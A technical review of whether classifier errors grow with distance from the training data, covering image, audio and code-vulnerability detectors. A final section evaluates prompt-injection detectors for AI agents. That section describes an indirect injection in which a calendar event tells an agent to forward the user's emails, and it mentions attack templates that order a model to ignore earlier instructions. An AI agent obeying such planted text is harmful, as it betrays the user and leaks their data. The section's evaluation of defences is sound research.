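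If L is large, misses can also occur very near training positives. With L = 200 instead of 2, the radius in the first example shrinks from 0.2 to 0.002. L must be large if the classifier gives very different scores to training points that are close together. For example, if a positive scoring 0.9 and a negative scoring 0.1 lie 0.05 apart, L is at least 0.8/0.05 = 16, and the radius around the positive is at most 0.025. Adding more positives nearby cannot bring L below 16 as long as those two scores stay the same.

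L is hard to estimate for deep networks. Each layer has its own constant, and the product of these constants is an upper limit for the whole network. Ten layers with a constant of 2 give a limit of 1,024, so a margin of 0.4 gives a guaranteed radius of about 0.0004. Brau and colleagues call such estimates overly pessimistic and note that attention layers, which most current text models contain, have no finite constant, unlike other standard layers. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) discusses a tighter alternative, the local Lipschitz constant, which is roughly the steepest slope near the input. A tighter estimate can enlarge the guaranteed radius, but it cannot help where the score really is steep, and small changes to an embedding do cause errors in some classifiers.

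L also depends on the embedding. For a linear classifier that reads a fixed embedding, L is the length of the classifier's weight vector. With an independent encoder, a finite L may not exist, because two texts can have the same embedding but get different scores from the classifier. The proof therefore applies only to distances in an embedding that determines the classifier's score. In any other space, only experiments can show whether errors are linked to distance.

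### From distance to density

Some early work used the density of nearby training examples instead of the distance to one example. In *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The pattern of active and inactive units divides the input space into regions, in each of which the network computes a single linear function. Most test inputs to a deep network fall into regions with no training examples, so Ji and colleagues estimated the error in a region from training examples in all regions, giving more weight to examples whose patterns differ from that region's in fewer units.

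Let ρᵢ be the weighted share of training examples around region i, so that the shares of all regions add up to 1. With N training examples, the following holds with a probability greater than 1 − δ:

expected error around region i ≤ training error around region i + (1/ρᵢ) × √[ln(2/δ) / (2N)]

The last term doubles when the density halves, so the bound is weaker where training examples are sparse.

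The result depends on several assumptions:

- The error on each example lies between 0 and 1.
- Examples are independent draws, and the expected error refers to datasets with the same number of examples in each region and the same distribution within it. A new kind of attack would violate this.
- The network is fixed in advance. In the experiments, however, it had learned from the same examples that supplied the training error.

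The bound also applies to a weighted average over surrounding regions, not to the error in the region itself. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bias does not disappear with more data.

The bound is too loose to serve as an error rate. With the experiments' values of 42,500 training images and δ = 0.001, the last term is about 0.0095/ρᵢ. This exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, in any region whose share ρᵢ is below about 1%. At most 105 regions can have a larger share, and a deep network has far more regions. The bound is useful only for ranking inputs by reliability.

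The bound ranked test images well. Ji and colleagues trained two network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and discarded the test images with the highest bounds. Accuracy rose from 70–73% on all images to about 90% on those kept for CIFAR-100, and from 91–92% to 98–99% for CIFAR-10. The accuracies for the kept images are averages over many thresholds, including strict ones that keep few images, so they do not measure the gain from discarding any particular share.

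The bound's performance cannot be attributed to density alone, because the bound also includes the training error nearby. Entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, did about as well without using the training data. The table gives the AUROC for ranking wrong decisions above right ones.

| Score | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-100, VGG16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet50 |
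|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density bound | 0.907 | 0.889 | 0.864 | 0.827 |
| Entropy | 0.914 | 0.890 | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| Distance to nearest cluster | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| Distance to nearest class | 0.669 | 0.471 | 0.739 | 0.476 |

On the ResNet50 networks, distance to the nearest class ranked errors slightly worse than guessing, while distance to the nearest cluster of training embeddings ranked them fairly well.

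### Tests on individual inputs

Philipsen and Moeslund (2020), in *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, plotted a network's error on new 3D scans against the distance to the nearest training scan. They saw a clear upward trend but gave no correlation coefficient. They work on automating slaughterhouses and wanted a system to request help when it was likely to be wrong.

Their network, however, was an autoencoder rather than a classifier. An autoencoder compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and "error" meant how badly it rebuilt the scan. Engineers often use this kind of error to detect unfamiliar inputs, so the plot may mainly show that two measures of unfamiliarity agree. A classifier only has to put an input on the correct side of a threshold, and it may do so even when an autoencoder would rebuild that input badly.

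*LADI v2* (2024) extends the test to classification, using aerial photographs of disasters. It measures distance from each photograph to its nearest training photograph in the embedding space of CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text, and error as the total difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels. The average and the variance of the error both appeared to increase with distance. The growing variance fits the m/L argument, since a distant input can still get a good prediction. But the plot combines a validation set with a test set that was farther from the training data and harder on average, so other differences between the two sets may explain part of the trend.

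The most careful of these tests found a real but weak link between distance and error. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Gogulapati measured the distance from each image to the average embedding of its predicted class, computed from held-out images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Misclassified images were farther away on average (0.714 against 0.558), but distance was worse at ranking errors than the classifier's confidence (AUROC 0.822 against 0.923). There were 48 errors among the 5,000 images rated most reliable by distance, compared with 8 among the 5,000 rated most reliable by entropy.

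Adding distance to confidence and entropy made the ranking worse, lowering the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881, but distance may still have contained extra information. Gogulapati combined the scores with a logistic regression fitted to 1,000 images, only 76 of them misclassified, and suggests that the regression let noise in the distances reorder images that confidence had ranked well. The experiment also used a single training run and a simple distance that ignores correlations between dimensions.

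Distance can help explain errors even if it predicts them no better than confidence does. A classifier may become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and its confidence would then already reflect some of the effect of distance. A more serious limitation is that Gogulapati's test images, like those in Ji and colleagues' table, came from the same source as the training images, so few of them probably fell into a coverage gap.

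### Distance between whole datasets

Other researchers compare entire datasets, hoping to predict a classifier's accuracy on new data without labelling it. A common measure is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of two sets of embeddings:

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)]

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when both the means and the covariances match.

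In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether errors increase with distance, using classifiers trained on clean photographs and then given corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy versions. Two corrupted datasets had almost the same Fréchet distance from the training data, 223.36 and 224.04, but the classifier's accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. A second distance measure gave a similar result, with accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73% at nearly equal distances.

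Xie and colleagues proposed measuring how far apart the classes lie within the new data. Their dispersion score groups the new images by predicted label and compares the mean of each group, μⱼ, with the overall mean μ̄:

dispersion = log { [m₁‖μ̄ − μ₁‖² + … + mₖ‖μ̄ − μₖ‖²] / (k − 1) }

Here mⱼ is the number of images in group j, and k is the number of classes. The score uses neither the training data nor the true labels. The table shows how well each measure predicted the error across corrupted datasets, averaged over three network designs. R² is the share of the variation in error that a straight-line fit accounts for, and rank correlation shows only how well the measure ranks the datasets by error.

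| Training images | Fréchet, R² | Dispersion, R² | Fréchet, rank correlation | Dispersion, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.874 | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.847 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.987 |

Ranking the datasets by distance therefore put them in nearly the right order of error, despite the conspicuous exceptions. Predictions based on distance were least accurate where the error was high, where a developer would most need them.

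A bound on the error of the best possible classifier helps to explain why separability did better. For two classes that make up shares p and q of the data,

lowest possible error ≤ 2pq / (1 + pqΔ)

where Δ measures the distance between the two classes' embeddings. With equal shares, the bound is 50% at Δ = 0, 25% at Δ = 4 and 5% at Δ = 36. Distance from the training data does not appear in it. A corruption might move every image a long way in a direction that the classifier ignores and do no harm, while a smaller movement that pushes the classes together causes many errors.

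The bound is only part of the explanation, because a deployed classifier keeps its old boundary. If a shift moves both classes to the same side of that boundary, they can remain as separable as before, but the classifier gives every input the same label. The dispersion score would still fall, because it groups images by predicted label and there would be only one group. The score's success is therefore evidence about the classifier's predictions as well as the embedding. Consistent with this, the score did worse when Xie and colleagues grouped the images with a clustering algorithm instead.

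These results also do not rule out that more data would help, since training on corrupted images could change the embedding and separate the classes again. Averages over a dataset can also hide the errors that matter most for a filter. If attacks make up 1% of its traffic, missing all of them lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

### Which inputs to compare

Even a test on individual inputs can fail to show whether errors increase with distance if it compares the wrong groups. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that detects coughs in audio recordings. They measured each recording's Mahalanobis distance from the mean embedding of coughs that the classifier had detected in a validation set. In 12,161 test recordings, the classifier detected 1,899 coughs, missed 805, mistook 1,269 other sounds for coughs and correctly rejected 8,188.

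False alarms were farther from the reference coughs than correctly detected coughs were (an average distance of 63.4 versus 44.7), and distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.86. Among recordings the classifier labeled as non-coughs, however, those closer to the reference coughs were more likely to be missed coughs (AUROC 0.82).

The missed coughs lay relatively close to known coughs, but Solkhan and colleagues were comparing them with true negatives, such as speech, breathing and background noise. This result is compatible with a coverage gap, because even an unusual cough will probably resemble other coughs more than it resembles someone talking. Suppose caught coughs had an average distance of 45, missed coughs 80 and true negatives 150. The misses would be much closer than the true negatives but also much farther than the caught coughs, as a coverage gap predicts.

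Testing for a coverage gap requires comparing missed positives with caught positives. Solkhan and colleagues do not report this comparison. Comparing all errors with all correct decisions is not an adequate substitute, because true negatives make up 81% of the correct decisions in their data and would dominate the result.

The reference set can bias even the right comparison. Solkhan and colleagues measured distance in the same embedding the classifier uses to make its decisions, and their reference set contains only coughs the classifier caught. Because the classifier flags one part of that space and the missed coughs fall outside it, missed coughs would probably lie farther from the average caught cough than other caught coughs do, even if the training data covered every kind of cough. A fairer reference set would include every cough in the training data, caught or missed, and measuring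 distance with an independent encoder would provide a further check.

The caught positives must also come from data that were not used to compute the reference. In the cough study, caught coughs had an average distance of 30.8 in the validation set and 44.7 in the test set, because the mean and covariance were computed from the validation coughs. A cutoff of 39.5 kept 71.1% of the validation coughs but only 21.3% of the test coughs. Comparing missed test coughs with caught validation coughs could make the misses look unusually distant because of this effect alone.

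Labels and recording conditions can distort the result too. One reviewer listened to 176 of the supposed misses and heard no cough in 12.5% of them, so some were probably labelling errors. Another 29.5% were clear, ordinary coughs. Solkhan and colleagues attribute these to a weakness in the classifier's features, but they did not measure how far these coughs were from the training examples, and a cough that sounds ordinary to a person may still be unlike them. Background noise obscured a further 27.3%. Noise can both move a recording away from the training positives and make the cough harder to hear, so misses could be farther away on average without distance being the cause. Comparing missed and caught coughs at similar noise levels would reduce that problem. Plotting the miss rate against distance would then show whether misses increase steadily or only among the most distant inputs. One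 test on vulnerable code has plotted errors this way, using ten distance bands.

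## A code vulnerability detector tested at increasing distance

Ievtushenko and colleagues tested detectors of vulnerable C and C++ code at increasing distance from the training data. Accuracy fell steeply with distance, but several of the worst failures had little to do with it.

### Pairs of nearly identical functions

The positives in this study are functions with a security flaw, and the negatives are the same functions after a developer fixed it. The two versions often differ by a few tokens, such as an added check on a buffer's length. Telling them apart is much harder than telling vulnerable code from arbitrary harmless code, where a detector can do well by recognising a project's naming style. Risse and Böhme, in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, found that detectors with up to 70% accuracy on ordinary tests could not distinguish vulnerable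 functions from patched ones.

The pairs come from three existing collections: PrimeVul, introduced with a paired test in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu et al., 2024); TitanVul, from *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li et al., 2025); and VulGate. Ievtushenko and colleagues kept seven classes of memory and resource flaws and removed duplicates and incomplete records, which reduced 12,190 pairs to 8,065. If a pair was longer than 1,500 characters, they kept only the changed lines and up to eight lines of context, so that the flaw would fit within the 512 tokens the smaller detector can read. This trimming depends on knowing which lines changed, and a real scanner would not have that information.

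They set aside 845 pairs for testing, in five groups:

| Test group | Pairs | What is new compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 238 | Nothing in particular |
| Familiar patterns | 160 | Only the functions themselves |
| New patterns | 178 | The kind of fix |
| New projects | 148 | The whole project, such as PostgreSQL |
| Later dates | 121 | Flaws disclosed in 2024 |

A "pattern" here is a cluster of similar fixes. Ievtushenko and colleagues compared the changed lines within each flaw class character by character, clustered the similar ones and withheld some clusters from training. They treat the last three test groups as out-of-distribution.

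The two detectors tested were CodeBERT, an encoder with 125 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 7 billion. CodeBERT's training included a contrastive term, which pulls embeddings with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. On the whole test set, accuracy was 0.614 for CodeBERT and 0.627 for Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 0.5 for guessing. CodeBERT flagged 41.9% of the patched functions as vulnerable.

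Wrong labels can explain only a little of this. Ding and colleagues checked samples from PrimeVul by hand and found that 86% of the functions labelled vulnerable by one method were vulnerable, and 92% of those labelled by the other. If one in ten of the functions labelled vulnerable were harmless, a perfect detector would still agree with 95% of the labels in a paired test.

### Why the nearest neighbour and an early layer worked best

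Ievtushenko and colleagues first looked for the distance measure that best separated the OOD groups from the familiar ones. They tried every layer of CodeBERT, before and after fine-tuning, with and without whitening, and with 1 to 100 neighbours. The best setting used the third layer of the original CodeBERT, whitened embeddings and cosine distance to the single nearest training function. Its AUROC, averaged over the three OOD groups, was 0.739.

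A diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores correlations between dimensions, reached at most 0.547. Nearest-neighbour distance on the same unwhitened embeddings, which is the fairer comparison, reached 0.710. Most of the difference therefore comes from the distance formula.

Ievtushenko and colleagues attribute the failure of Mahalanobis distance to the many separate clusters formed by different projects and flaws. The paired design probably worsens the failure. The distance is measured from the mean of each class, and the two means nearly coincide because every vulnerable training function has a patched version close by.

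Chatbot requests provide a contrast. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a language model to sort requests into as many as 150 classes. Each class formed a tight cluster. The cosine similarity between a request and its class mean averaged 0.96, while the similarity between different class means was about 0. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect requests from unknown classes gave an AUROC of 0.984.

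The diagonal shortcut is unlikely to be the main cause. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) reports AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.97 for detecting out-of-domain requests using a diagonal covariance matrix, even with only five or ten training examples per class. But requests are very different from code, so testing the full Mahalanobis distance on the code embeddings would give better evidence.

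For code, the AUROC fell from 0.739 with one neighbour to 0.676 with ten and 0.598 with a hundred. Using more neighbours hides a single close match, such as a similar function from the same project. The nearest training function's twin is also usually among the neighbours, so ten neighbours may represent only about five different functions.

Near-copies in the training data could add to the advantage of using a single neighbour. Ievtushenko and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the text, which match only if two texts are identical. Ding and colleagues found that after such a check, an earlier dataset still had copies of 3.3% of its test samples in the training data, because the copies differed in spacing. Functions with small edits would also pass this check. A familiar test function with a near-copy in the training data gets a very small distance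 only if k is small.

Layer 3 had a modest advantage, with a best AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.711 at layer 1 and 0.708 at layer 12. Early layers carry surface features, such as naming and punctuation, that tend to differ between projects and periods. New patterns were easiest to recognise at layer 10 (0.718, compared with 0.697 at layer 3), perhaps because recognising an unfamiliar fix depends less on surface features.

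Layer 0 scored exactly 0.500. Ievtushenko and colleagues used the embedding of the marker that opens every input. Before the first layer, that embedding is the same for all functions, so no distance computed from it could do better than guessing. They instead interpret the score as showing that embeddings without context lack information.

The researchers attribute the weaker results in late layers to fine-tuning, which they think discards information that the label does not require. Their evidence for this is weak. The best fine-tuned version scored 0.735, almost the same as the original's 0.739. The published score for each layer also appears to be the best across all versions, including the one without fine-tuning, so if fine-tuning alone had damaged the late layers, the original CodeBERT should have kept those scores high. The researchers also chose the best setting by its results on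 the test groups, and the average over all whitened settings was only 0.613, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

### Accuracy by distance

To see whether errors increase with distance, Ievtushenko and colleagues sorted the 1,690 test functions by distance from the training data and divided them into ten bands of 169. The fine-tuned CodeBERT's accuracy was 0.834 in the nearest band and 0.479, about the level of guessing, in the farthest. They also report an accuracy of 0.716 for the nearest three bands together and 0.534 for the farthest four. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply the approximate values in between:

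| Distance band | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | 0.834 |
| 2–3 | 0.66 |
| 4–6 | 0.62 |
| 7–9 | 0.55 |
| 10 (farthest) | 0.479 |

Half of the total fall in accuracy occurs between the nearest band and the two after it. Accuracy declines more gently from the second band onwards. Near-copies of training functions would produce this pattern, because the detector could have memorized their labels.

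Ranking the functions by distance nevertheless separated the detector's errors from its correct predictions with an AUROC of only 0.593. The two results are compatible because more than 80% of CodeBERT's errors lie in the eight middle bands, where accuracy changes much less. Of roughly 650 errors, about 28 were in the nearest band and 88 in the farthest. Even ranking the functions only by their row in the five-row table, with ties broken at random, gives an AUROC of about 0.60.

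The paired design also limits how well any distance can rank errors. Twins lie close together, so their distances from the training data are nearly equal. If the detector gives both the same label, one verdict is right and the other wrong, and distance can hardly tell which. The reported results show how often this happens, because

accuracy = share of pairs with both labels right + ½ × share of pairs with the same label

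CodeBERT labelled both functions correctly in about 29% of pairs, gave both the same label in about 64%, and got both wrong in the remaining 7%. About 83% of all errors and 52% of all correct labels therefore come from same-label pairs. When a random error and a random correct label both come from such pairs, which happens 43% of the time, distance can rank them no better than chance on average. If the two functions in each pair had exactly equal distances, even a perfect ranking of the pairs would give an AUROC of only 1 − 0.43/2, or about 0.79. The observed 0.593 is still weak, but the maximum was well below 1.

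Accuracy combines misses and false alarms. CodeBERT flagged 16.7% of patched functions in the nearest band and 63.1% in the farthest. If half the functions in each band are vulnerable, its miss rate rose from about 17% to about 41%. In the farthest band, it would then have flagged about 59% of vulnerable functions and 63% of patched ones, so a flag there would not help identify vulnerable functions.

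These distances are measured to the nearest training function, vulnerable or not. Measuring only to vulnerable functions would probably have changed little, because each non-vulnerable training function has a vulnerable twin close by. For the same reason, the study cannot show what happens when positives are missing from a region full of negatives, as when a new attack resembles ordinary email. Ievtushenko and colleagues also did not add training examples near the distant functions and retrain, which would show how many of the errors came from a coverage gap.

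They suggest relying on the detector only for nearby code. But even in the nearest three bands, it flagged 33.7% of patched functions, and a developer would need another way to check the 70% of the code outside those bands.

They also used distances from the original CodeBERT to predict the errors of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Its accuracy fell from 0.680 in the nearest band to 0.539 in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78. Distance ranked its errors with an AUROC of 0.556. Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that confidence alone would fail to flag the distant code. Average confidence doesn't show this, because a model can be overconfident everywhere and still be less confident when it is wrong. The paper gives no AUROC for confidence to compare with the 0.556, and in Gogulapati's test on images, confidence ranked errors better than distance did.

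### New projects, later dates and use-after-free flaws

The most distant test group did not have the lowest accuracy. The average distance was about 0.49 for the familiar groups, about 0.65 for new patterns and new projects, and 0.705 for later dates. CodeBERT's accuracy was 0.574 on later dates but only 0.517 on new projects. This difference has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra distance of the later functions lowered accuracy. Some of the later functions may come from projects that CodeBERT had seen in training.

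Ievtushenko and colleagues describe CodeBERT as raising too many false alarms on new projects and missing too many vulnerable functions on later dates. They report that later dates had the highest miss rate, at 45.5%, but their other figures imply a rate of 45.9% on new projects. This follows from the accuracy of 0.517 and false-alarm rate of 50.7% on new projects, because each group contains equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions. CodeBERT therefore missed vulnerable functions about equally often in both groups. The groups differed in false alarms, which affected about 40% of patched functions from later dates, compared with 50.7% of those from new projects.

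From the comparison of groups, Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that high distance is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for severe failure. The results on later dates support the claim that distance is not sufficient. The results for each class of flaw cast doubt on whether it is necessary:

| Flaw | Test functions | Average distance | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
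| Out-of-bounds write | 234 | 0.546 | 0.722 | 23.9% | 31.6% |
| Unchecked buffer copy | 82 | 0.595 | 0.671 | 26.8% | 39.0% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 290 | 0.557 | 0.669 | 28.3% | 37.9% |
| Null pointer use | 290 | 0.659 | 0.600 | 31.7% | 48.3% |
| Other buffer errors | 500 | 0.566 | 0.596 | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Double free | 106 | 0.655 | 0.557 | 52.8% | 35.8% |
| Use after free | 240 | 0.566 | 0.542 | 44.2% | 47.5% |

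A use-after-free flaw occurs when a program releases a block of memory and later uses it again. CodeBERT did worse on use-after-free functions than on any other class, despite 1,636 training samples. Their average distance was slightly below that of the whole test set, which is about 0.58 based on the group averages. CodeBERT was also less accurate on them than on the later-date functions, which were much farther away. If accuracy close to guessing counts as severe failure, then severe failure can occur without high distance.

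However, an average can hide variation. CodeBERT might handle nearby use-after-free flaws well and fail on distant ones, but Ievtushenko and colleagues do not break down this class by distance. Flaw classes are also not entirely independent of distance, contrary to what they suggest. Average distance and accuracy have a correlation of about −0.48 across the seven classes, although seven overlapping classes are too few to establish a trend.

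They suggest that short snippets do not contain enough information to follow how a program allocates and releases memory. The release and the later use may be in different functions, or the shortening step may have removed one of them. This would be an architectural weakness, because more snippets of the same kind would not supply the missing code.

*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) partly supports this view. Its baseline, a small code model that reads only the function, correctly classified 46.6% of 58 use-after-free functions from PrimeVul, its worst result among 15 common flaw types. A much larger model, trained to reason about the function together with relevant code from elsewhere in the program, reached 53.4%, a gain of only four functions, and use-after-free remained the worst class. The same change raised accuracy on access-control flaws from 52% to 79%. These results suggest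 that missing context is only part of the problem. However, use-after-free was not the worst class on TitanVul, and this is not a fully independent replication because Ievtushenko and colleagues also used functions from both collections.

### What pair accuracy shows

Ievtushenko and colleagues also found that CodeBERT labelled both functions correctly in 39.5% of familiar pairs, 22.5% of pairs with new patterns, 19.8% of pairs from later dates and 18.9% of pairs from new projects. A detector that guessed each label independently with even odds would get both right in 25% of pairs. Because the three OOD groups fell below this, the researchers conclude that the detector systematically misjudges the change that fixed the flaw.

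A detector can fall below 25% without doing so. If it gives both members of a pair the same label, it can never get both right, so a detector that flags every function scores 0% on pairs while its accuracy is still 50%. Systematic error about the fix would look different: the detector would often flag the patched function and pass the vulnerable one. For two of the groups, the reported accuracies make it possible to count such reversals:

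| | Both right | Same label | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New projects | 18.9% | 65.6% | 15.5% |
| Later dates | 19.8% | 75.2% | 5.0% |
| Separate coin tosses | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Neither group shows systematic reversal. CodeBERT gave both functions in most pairs the same label. When it labelled them differently, it was right more often than wrong. On later dates, it got about 24 pairs right and reversed 6, so it had some ability to recognise a fix. On new projects, the counts were 28 and 23, which is compatible with guessing. Pair accuracy is almost the same in the two groups, so it doesn't show that their reversal rates are very different.

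Language models behave similarly without any fine-tuning for the task. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave 68 models 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. Only three models labelled both functions correctly in more than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from coin tosses. To separate the ability to recognise a fix from the tendency to flag, Cichoń and Dmitruk scored each model by the share of pairs it labelled correctly minus the share it reversed. A model that flags each function independently with probability p gets both labels right with probability p(1 − p) and reverses them equally often, so its expected score is zero for any p. The score was indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models.

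In 64 models, the two verdicts agreed more often than independent verdicts would. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text the two functions share determines the verdict. On their metric, CodeBERT scores about 0.03 on new projects and 0.15 on later dates.

A classifier may be able to separate a vulnerable function from its patched twin even when their embeddings are nearly identical, so a small distance alone does not explain why both get the same label. Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. On pairs of similar length, the typical probe scored the vulnerable function above its patched twin 78% of the time. The written verdicts of the six models they examined more closely ranked the vulnerable function higher in only 50% to 57% of all pairs. Ranking two functions is easier than labelling each one separately, and the probes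 mostly detected code that a patch had added. When the patch removed code, their typical score fell to 55%. Still, for many pairs the activations contained a usable difference that the verdicts did not reflect. Nobody has run the same test on Ievtushenko and colleagues' CodeBERT.

### False alarms near vulnerable code

To explain the false alarms, Ievtushenko and colleagues looked at relative distance to the two classes instead of overall distance. For each patched test function, they compared the average distance to its ten nearest vulnerable training functions with the average distance to its ten nearest patched ones. They then sorted the 845 patched functions by how much closer they were to vulnerable code. CodeBERT flagged about 8 functions (9.4%) in the tenth relatively closest to patched code and about 50 (58.8%) in the tenth relatively closest to vulnerable code.

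These false alarms occur because the functions are close to training examples with the wrong label. The ratio of the two distances ranked the false alarms with an AUROC of 0.636, somewhat better than overall distance did for all errors.

The effect on a typical function is small, however. On average, vulnerable code made up 51.1% of the ten nearest neighbours of a function that CodeBERT falsely flagged and 46.0% of those of a function it correctly passed, a difference of half a neighbour. The distance to vulnerable code divided by the distance to patched code averaged 1.002 for falsely flagged functions and 1.032 for correctly passed ones. The falsely flagged functions were therefore almost equally close to both classes on average, although Ievtushenko and colleagues describe them as trapped in vulnerable neighbourhoods. The correctly passed functions were slightly closer to patched code.

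As in the cough study, part of the association may come from measuring closeness in the embedding of the classifier that made the predictions. Ievtushenko and colleagues used the third layer, well before the final decision, so measuring closeness this way does not guarantee an association.

The same idea might explain CodeBERT's false alarms on new projects, but not its misses. New projects were the only group whose patched functions were, on average, closer to the mean of the vulnerable class than to the mean of the patched class. Ievtushenko and colleagues think unfamiliar macros and coding conventions push safe code towards the vulnerable class. But the same conventions appear in the vulnerable version of each function and should push it in the same direction. That would produce more false alarms and fewer misses, but CodeBERT still missed 46% of the vulnerable functions in new projects.

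## What prompt-injection detectors learn from their training data

Researchers can also look for a coverage gap in the training data without measuring distances. They can search a detector's training set for the attacks it later misses, or retrain the detector without part of the set and see which additional attacks it misses. Several recent studies have done this for detectors of prompt injection and related attacks.

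A prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. An indirect injection reaches the model through material it reads for the user. For example, an attacker might write in a calendar event's description that an AI agent (a language model that can use tools) should forward the user's emails. When the agent looks up the event, it receives the description and the user's request as one stream of text and may follow either. A prompt-injection detector is a small classifier that screens each tool output before the agent reads it and drops whatever it flags. A false alarm can make the agent fail a harmless task.

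### Familiar attacks in unfamiliar places

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. AgentDojo simulates an agent that handles office work, travel, banking and chat messages, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. For the two agent benchmarks, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task with and without attacks, and labelled an output as injected if the two versions differed. Since τ-bench has no attacks of its own, Liu added instructions from another collection, InjecAgent, to product names.

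The table gives the recall of five of the detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Training data | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Includes full BIPIA inputs, and InjecAgent attacks as short prompts | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | Includes injections in documents and tool outputs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Sheltron | Agent inputs, according to its developers | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
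| Prismor | Two collections of prompts | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Not public; developers mention no agent inputs | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |

A detector's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Across all fifteen detectors, the rank correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.28.

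Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough for an audit of their training data. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training set, including the surrounding emails, tables and code. BIPIA splits its attacks into training and test halves. PIGuard's training set contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half. PIGuard's 95.1% score comes from test-half attacks alone, and including the training half would raise it only to 97.9%, so memorised attack wording explains little of the score. But the test attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document, so PIGuard had been trained on differently worded attacks of the same form.

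PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts that paired an attack with a generic task. When the same attacks appeared inside tool outputs on τ-bench, it caught 52.1% of them, compared with 55.8% of the outputs that carried one of the nine attacks it had never seen. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help PIGuard detect the attack in a different form.

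Horizon-Labs, by contrast, had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Liu searched the five sources in its training data that contain injections in documents or tool outputs and found no attack text from either benchmark or from BIPIA. But the training data and the agent benchmarks both contained structured tool output with planted instructions. Liu concludes that this match in form, rather than overlap in attack wording, determines where a detector works. If so, collecting more attack sentences may not fix a detector's failures on forms of input missing from its training data.

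The audit could find only exact copies, apart from differences in spacing and capitals, so Horizon-Labs may still have trained on paraphrases of the benchmark attacks. The τ-bench comparison is also less precise than it looks. Judging from the two percentages, only about a hundred of the 584 injected outputs carried an unseen attack, and these repeated the same nine instructions. If those nine happened to be easy to detect, familiarity could still have raised the detection rate by several percentage points.

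### Limits of comparing different detectors

Besides their training data, the detectors differ in size (PIGuard has 184 million parameters and Horizon-Labs 308 million) and in the pretrained models they start from. A cleaner experiment would train one architecture twice, once on attacks in short prompts and once on the same attacks in tool outputs.

Form alone also does not explain several results. Sheltron trained on agent inputs but caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. PIGuard caught 52.7% of the attacks on one agent benchmark and 2.1% on the other, though neither benchmark's form is known to be in its training data. Prismor did well on AgentDojo even though it trained on prompts, which have a different form. Liu attributes this to the wording of AgentDojo's attack templates, which contain explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions, much as direct prompt injections do.

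Some of PIGuard's misses on AgentDojo may come from a gap in its harmless training examples instead. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injected outputs but also flagged 20% of the harmless ones. It gave a malicious score of 1.00 to an output that only confirmed a password update. A 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold above the scores of almost all these harmless outputs, and almost all the attacks score below that threshold. Training on harmless tool outputs might lower their scores, so that a lower threshold could catch many of the missed attacks without adding any attack examples to the training data.

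The 585 harmless outputs in the AgentDojo test are 195 outputs counted three times, once for each attack template, so the scores of only two or three outputs determine the threshold for a 1% limit. The 2.1% could change a great deal if those few outputs were different. PIGuard caught 7.9% on five other attack templates, which is still poor, but that test used the same harmless outputs.

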